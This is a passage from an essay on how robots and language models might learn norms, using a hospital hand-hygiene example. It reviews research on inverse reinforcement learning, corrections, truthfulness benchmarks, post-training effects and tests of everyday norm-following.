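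The pedagogic model also predicted the teachers' actions better than the literal model did, but inferred their rewards less accurately. Shah and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they tried to learn people's biases. The model that best predicts the nurse's movements might therefore be the wrong one for inferring her goals.

### Using language to point out what matters

A nurse who tells the robot "This is about the patient, not the door" doesn't have to demonstrate every case in which the patient and the door call for different behaviour. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use instructions this way in *Masked IRL*, to tell a learner which parts of a scene matter. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table, near a laptop and a person. If the demonstrator's path curves away from the laptop and towards the person, she may want to protect the laptop, stay near the person,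 or both, or she may simply like curved paths.

The robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the objects and the person. For an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model GPT-4o marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form a mask $m$. During training, the system adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises any change in the learned reward if that number is supposed to be irrelevant:

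$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to its $j$th number. Suppose shifting the person's position changes the reward from 5 to 5.3. The penalty is 0.3 if the mask marks that position as irrelevant, and zero if it marks it as relevant. The system adds this masking loss to the usual IRL loss, so the reward also has to fit the demonstrations.

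Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but one wrong mark could remove an important one. With the penalty, the learner can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters. In the experiments, deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o.

Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. Their method beat earlier language-based IRL by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. It also did better on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations in which two experts guided the arm by hand.

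Instructions can be ambiguous too. "Stay away" could refer to the laptop, the table or the person. The researchers gave another language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked what would explain the difference between the two paths. If the demonstrator had swung wide of the laptop, "Stay away from the laptop" would explain both her words and her path, neither of which would have been enough alone to establish what she meant.

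GPT-5's answers included the correct reading of the instructions 76.4% of the time, but the test was fairly easy, with six preferences that each concerned the distance to one object. The researchers also trained the reward models on the most accurate of five rounds of answers, which an engineer couldn't identify without already knowing what the instructions meant. For both reasons, the reported benefit of clarifying instructions is probably too high.

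This use of language assumes that the speaker mentions what matters and that the robot's description of the scene includes it. If the description leaves out the patient's curtain, no mask can mark it as relevant. *Show or Tell?* studied a related problem using a cooperative teaching game in which teacher and learner did not always perceive the same things. These differences in perception harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

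### Asking about what varies

Suppose the nurses on the ward rub in the gel for anything from 5 to 30 seconds. The duration may not matter to them, or it may matter but they don't always pay attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives a formula that shows why recordings can't settle this. It makes the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

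where $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as rubbing time, $\theta_i$ is how much the person values it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they pay to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects behaviour, so someone who doesn't care about a feature and someone who doesn't attend to it produce the same recordings.

The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this with the variation from simulated demonstrators who either pursue that feature or ignore it, and works out which set of features people most likely neglected. A language model first removes features that probably don't matter, such as the mug's distance from an apple. The robot then names the features it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.

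The researchers tested the requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations after a request with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. With the range of possible rewards scaled to 1, the new demonstrations improved the result by 0.021 after an explanation, but worsened it by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot.

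Most of this advantage seems to come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After an explanation, it treated them as strong evidence about the named feature and weak evidence about the others. Without this weighting, the explanation condition also made the result worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically reliable. Still, the explanations affected what people attended to. Most people who received one said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. Explanations didn't reliably reduce the effort people reported. Five of the 12 people preferred explanations, and another five preferred to watch the robot first.

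The study didn't test whether asking questions can distinguish indifference from inattention. The researchers told participants in advance that all four features of the task mattered, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent to any of them. The explanations also always named the right feature, which a robot in use couldn't guarantee.

The method can also miss a feature that never varies. If no nurse in the recordings wears gloves, the robot could conclude from this consistency that the nurses carefully avoid gloves. It would then have no reason to ask about them.

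### What does a correction reveal?

A robot that acts can get into situations that no nurse demonstrated, and corrections provide evidence about those situations, as expert answers do in DAgger. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret corrections, demonstrations, instructions and even switching the robot off in the same way. Each is a choice from a set of options, and each option stands for some behaviour by the robot. The probability that a person chooses option $c$ is proportional to

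$$e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))},$$

where $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that $c$ stands for, $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is how reliably the person chooses well.

| What the nurse does | What she could have done instead | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | Demonstrated it in any other way | Her way is among the best |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it in any other direction | The path her push leads to is among the best |
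| Presses the stop button | Left the robot alone | Standing still is better than what it was about to do |
| Gives an instruction | Said something else | What fits her words is better, on average, than what fits other words |

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the robot's gripper is dirty as it rolls towards a patient. The nurse has an 88% chance of pressing the button if stopping is 2 points better than carrying on, and a 12% chance if carrying on is 2 points better. A press therefore makes the odds that stopping is better about 7 times higher. But if she doesn't press it, the robot counts this just as strongly in favour of carrying on, even if she was looking at a monitor and never saw the robot. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot can be wrong about which options a person had.

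The timing of a correction may also carry information. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm that had to put shapes into holes of the matching colour and sometimes headed for the wrong place. The researchers trained one model to infer the intended hole from where people grabbed the arm and how they first moved it, and another to infer it from when people intervened. Combining the two gave better inferences than either alone for corrections made before the last tenth of the arm's path. When the researchers included later corrections, adding timing made the inferences worse than using position and movement alone.

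Timing didn't help either when the model could see where people let go of the arm, because they usually let go very close to the right hole. Timing is therefore most useful early in a correction, when the robot could start helping before the person has finished. Using it also assumes that people step in because of what the robot is doing wrong. But in earlier work with the same participants, people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent.

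A correction also leaves open how far it applies. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft without being shown the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the human removed one extra block, it removed the rest. The human could have wanted a gap in the wall, but the assistant had learned from many training houses what people usually build.

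When building unfamiliar houses with a simulated human, the assistant reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158 on average. Real players also needed fewer actions with it and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. Its success depended on a model of how people act while building, which the researchers had to train first. A ward robot would need a similar model of how nurses act, as well as experience of what they usually mean when they stop it.

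### Does an instruction escape the problem?

An instruction can cover a case that nobody has recorded. For example, "If the gel runs out, use the sink" distinguishes cleaning one's hands from pressing the dispenser's lever, without anyone having to empty the dispenser for a demonstration. An instruction can also state a purpose, which a camera can't record. But the robot still has to connect the words to behaviour.

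Jeon and colleagues make explicit the step from an instruction to behaviour. A reward function scores paths, not sentences, so a robot can't score "Do not go over the water" until something maps the sentence to a set of permitted paths. A programmer might supply this mapping, or the robot might learn it from examples of sentences and behaviour. Learning it from examples raises the same problem as learning from observation, because any finite set of examples fits many mappings. Adding definitions doesn't solve this, because each definition also needs interpreting.

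So an agent given an instruction still has to work out what the instruction means. The instruction helps when its words and the behaviour are ambiguous in different ways, as with "Stay away" and the path around the laptop, but not when they share an ambiguity. If the nurse presses the lever at the door and says, "Always clean your hands before you see a patient", her words and her action each fit both the In/Out rule and the five moments. She would have to add something like "and again if you touch the curtain", which she will do only if she realises that the robot might not know.

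If she doesn't realise it in advance, she may find out when the robot touches the curtain and then reaches for the patient. She can stop it and explain, which she couldn't do for a robot that only watched. But her correction works only if the robot applies it to new cases roughly as she would. Wittgenstein's pupil had an instruction, worked examples and a teacher who objected when he went wrong, and he still thought he was continuing in the same way.

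## Does training on human text supply the missing context?

An agent that already knew what nurses usually mean would need fewer instructions and corrections. A large language model might be such an agent, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including hygiene manuals, nursing textbooks and complaints about colleagues who skip the gel. This training is a form of behavioural cloning. The situation is a stretch of text, the action is the next word (or part of a word), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Training minimises the same logarithmic loss used to clone a robot policy. Engineers call a model with only this training a base model.

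Suppose 70% of writers who began "I had gloves on, so I" went on to say that they didn't clean their hands, and 30% said that they took the gloves off and cleaned their hands. Hand hygiene guidance requires the second, but the model with the lowest loss gives the first a probability of 70%, because the loss measures how well the model predicts what the writers wrote.

### Copied falsehoods and copied bugs

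*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) studies "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers a language model gives because it imitates what people write. A better imitator would be more likely to answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because many people write that. But it would make fewer errors that come from learning too little from its training text. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough.

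TruthfulQA tested language models on 817 questions designed to elicit common human misconceptions. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, although they did better on questions of the same form that didn't involve misconceptions. The results somewhat exaggerate GPT-3's failures, because 437 of the questions were what remained after the researchers discarded those that its largest version consistently answered correctly.

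Models copied programming errors too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Codex wrote more bugs when continuing code with subtle bugs than when continuing good code, even when instructed to write correct code. It was therefore capable of writing better code than it did after buggy code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that buggy code in the training data is more likely to be followed by more bugs, so a buggy continuation can be the better prediction. Larger versions of Codex wrote correct code more often overall, but the gap between their performance after good code and after buggy code widened.

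Imitation doesn't explain every failure with buggy code. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), the success rates of four models fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1% when the unfinished program contained a potential bug. The paper suggests that the models may have overlooked the small change that created the potential bug and completed the usual version of the program.

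Newer models do much better on common misconceptions. A January 2025 post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, introduced a two-answer version of TruthfulQA. According to the post, the strongest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, and the most capable models now often scored highest. But high scores may partly reflect how the answers are written. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and number of negations. It told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The researchers then removed 314 of the 790 answer pairs, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, close to guessing.

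Language models still have trouble with false beliefs that the user supplies. *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that, on real health questions containing false assumptions, GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but also accommodated it in 73%. Many answers must therefore have corrected the user and still given advice that relied on the false assumption.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models copy errors by giving them a record of their own earlier answers with mistakes inserted. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the models went on to make, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect.

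Next-word training doesn't determine whether a model tracks what is true or what sounds true, because the two usually match. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave partly trained models examples where they matched, such as the obviously false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested the models on claims where they differed, such as the surprising truth that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true.

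### What does later training add?

Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it. They may start with selected demonstrations, such as good answers written by people they have hired. The loss is still next-word prediction, but someone has now decided which answers are worth copying. Next-word prediction alone gives no reason to prefer the WHO's manual to a forum post, since both are human writing.

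Another method trains the language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to score answers in a way that fits their choices. This typically relies on the assumption, as in the Boltzmann model, that people choose better options more often. If people usually prefer "take the gloves off and clean your hands" to "gloves are enough", the first answer gets a higher score. The language model learns to produce answers with high scores. It can then give an answer that few writers gave, but the scores may also favour a misconception the judges share or a confident tone.

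Developers can also write down principles and have a model judge answers against them. This lets developers select one standard from the many that people express in writing, but the model still has to interpret the wording of the principles, as with any instruction.

For some tasks a computer can check the result, for example by running a program against a set of tests. This gives the model a standard that doesn't depend on what people usually write, much as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo. But the standard includes only what the tests check, and there is no comparable test for whether a nurse has been tactful.

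*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) gives direct evidence that later training moves models away from imitation. It compared base models with their further-trained versions and found that the base models matched human behaviour better in almost every case. The difference grew across successive generations of one model family.

Some of what later training appears to teach was already in the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In two base models, the probes correctly classified every negated test statement as true or false, but one model's answers barely reflected this information and the other's tended to rank false statements above true ones. Later training corrected such answers but did not improve those limited by the model's knowledge.

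Further training can also remove a useful sign that a model's answer may be wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested base models from five families on 22,267 factual queries, and each model gave only 38 to 104 confident wrong answers. The base models gave most of their wrong answers a low probability, which marked those answers as unreliable. After further training, the number of confident wrong answers rose by a factor of 10 to 35.

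### Do language models refute the objection?

A language model starts as a network of random numbers. After training that consists largely of predicting what people wrote, it can explain why nurses clean their hands, what they should do if the dispenser is empty, and why pressing an empty one doesn't count. This looks like a counterexample to the objection's fourth premise, that demonstrations don't supply the normative context to a learner that lacks it. Later training doesn't fully explain the success, since the probes found information in base models that the models didn't use in their answers.

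A defender of the objection can reply that human writing, unlike a log of lever presses, is full of praise, blame, correction and reasons. Nurses write that a colleague "should have known better", incident reports explain what went wrong, and textbooks give the purpose of each step. People wrote much of this to teach one another, so a model that learns hand hygiene from it has had millions of lessons, though they were intended for people rather than for the model.

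I think this reply is right about the narrower versions of the objection.

 

It supports the claim that lever presses, or even a full visual record of the ward, would not have been enough. It gives less support to the broadest version of the claim, in which the learner can also watch how people react to one another. A robot that overhears a senior nurse teaching a student is still only observing, and language models are trained on vast numbers of such lessons. At the start of training, "wrong" is only another word to predict, so the model also has to learn from the text what rebukes and reasons are for. Language models are therefore good evidence that a learner needs no prior grasp of a practice, as long as what it observes includes how people talk about that practice.

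An experiment could measure how much evaluations in text matter by training one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the evaluations removed. Removing them would be hard, because words such as "nurse", "clean" and "queue" already imply standards.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, raise a different difficulty. On Kripke's account, a community keeps a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct her, whereas a model under test is judged against a fixed record of judgements about fixed cases. This is a fair description of a benchmark, but it fits models in everyday use less well, because users complain about bad answers and developers retrain the models.

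### Tests of everyday norms

Being able to state a norm doesn't guarantee recognising when it applies. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,853 questions about videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so helping conflicts with staying safe. The model must choose the most appropriate next action from five options, then the best justification for it.

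The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video, it scored 22.1%. Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers built the test from questions that people agreed on, which favours the human score.

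EgoNormia asks models directly what would be appropriate, whereas *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives them an ordinary errand and leaves the norm unstated. Its 550 simulated scenes include crossing a road, joining a queue and using someone else's belongings, and the model can reach the goal with or without breaking the norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%.

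The researchers then tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro.

| What the model received | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Giving the model a description that mentioned no norm helped almost as much as giving it the rule. The model evidently knew many of the norms already but failed to connect them with the situation. The comparison probably overstates how many it knew, because people wrote the descriptions and their choice of facts already hints at the norm. The study also didn't check whether the norms from the database were relevant.

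Some of the failures may come from taking instructions literally. Without help, the three models never washed a used dish or returned a shared object when the norm required it. They had almost certainly learned these customs, but a model given one task may treat anything extra as unwanted.

As Li and colleagues point out, models could have learned norms like these in training, unlike the invented ones in NormGym.

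### Forming a rule and applying it

Barman and colleagues tested rule-following with arithmetic, where the correct answer is not in dispute. They used 214 pairs of school word problems, with both problems in a pair sharing the same structure. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking, and sells the rest for \$2 each. In the other, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for \$17 each. Both fit the formula $(a - b - c)d$.

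Ten models each solved the second problem directly, wrote a formula for the first, and applied their own formula to the numbers in the second. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about the same when solving directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but differed much more when applying their formulas (86.9% and 72.0%).

Qwen3-32B's success at applying its formulas fell to 43.5% when the numbers had up to 13 digits. It wrote 191 correct formulas in each condition, and 181 of them led to the right answer with the original numbers, but only 90 did with the long ones. Where a correct formula led to a wrong answer, the model had made an arithmetic error.

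A separate experiment trained six smaller models on addition and then gave them longer numbers. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with help aligning columns, 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

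Barman and colleagues argue that if a model had learned the rule for addition, its accuracy would decline gradually on longer sums, if at all. Occasional slips can't explain these sudden drops. If Llama-3.2-1B made errors at a constant rate per digit, then judging by its score on the trained lengths, it would still get nearly nine in ten 17-digit sums right. It seems to have learned a procedure tied to the lengths it had seen, similar to quus.

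However, the model may have lacked a way to keep track of the extra columns. The last row of the table shows that helping it do so makes a large difference. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate handling longer numerals from applying the rule. The results also don't follow from Kripke's argument, which applies equally to people.

### Missing rule or faulty execution?

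Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from knowledge by giving models all the information they needed. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning, even the best openly available model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps.

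Small errors add up here as they do for a cloned policy. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, its chance of completing $H$ steps falls to one half at about

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

That is 69 steps when $p$ is 0.99 and 693 when $p$ is 0.999. With written reasoning, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. Barman and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, so their results probably understate what those models can do. The ten models also don't include the strongest current ones.

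People also make mistakes on long sums. If someone forgets a carry while adding two 35-digit numbers, nobody concludes that she never learned addition, because she can usually recognise the mistake when it's pointed out. Her record differs from Llama-3.2-1B's, since a person who can reliably add 15-digit numbers on paper doesn't fail completely at 17-digit ones.

In another of Barman and colleagues' tests, the prompt gave a step-by-step rule for addition and asked for every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 90% with 5-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. A constant error rate per digit would have lowered it to about 48%, so the decline looks much like accumulated errors. But the model mostly wasn't using the rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct 5-digit sums had correct working. In one case it wrote zeros where the digits of the answer should have been and still gave the right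 sum at the end. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which rule the model followed, just as a nurse's lever press doesn't show why she pressed it.

### Bringing stored norms to a new demonstration

A ward robot with a language model could learn a great deal from a single recording of the nurse. It would probably infer that she was disinfecting her hands, and could infer that she would use a sink if the gel ran out and take off her gloves first. None of this is in the recording, but the model's training text provides sensible starting probabilities for her goals, in inverse planning terms. The text also provides information about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't supply.

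Those views can be wrong for a particular ward. Suppose the robot starts out 95% sure that staff follow the WHO's five moments, with a 5% chance that they follow the In/Out rule instead. It then sees a nurse touch the curtain and go straight to the patient without cleaning her hands again. It expects this 30% of the time if staff follow the five moments, because people forget, and 95% of the time if they follow the In/Out rule. Its confidence in the five moments falls only to 86%, then to 65% after a second nurse does the same and 37% after a third.

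The robot therefore treats the first two nurses as probably careless. This is useful if the hospital wants the WHO's standard, because the robot won't pick up the staff's bad habits so easily. But if the hospital has adopted the In/Out rule and wants the robot to follow it, the robot has misread two correct performances. The robot can't work out from the recordings which standard the hospital wants.

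Stored knowledge is least reliable where common practice and good practice differ, as with gloves, and where a custom is too local for anyone to have written about it. A robot could also have learned the right rule but fail to apply it, like the models in NormAct. The hospital could put its own policy in the robot's instructions, but when Zhao and colleagues stated the exact rule, the models still broke it in more than a third of trials.
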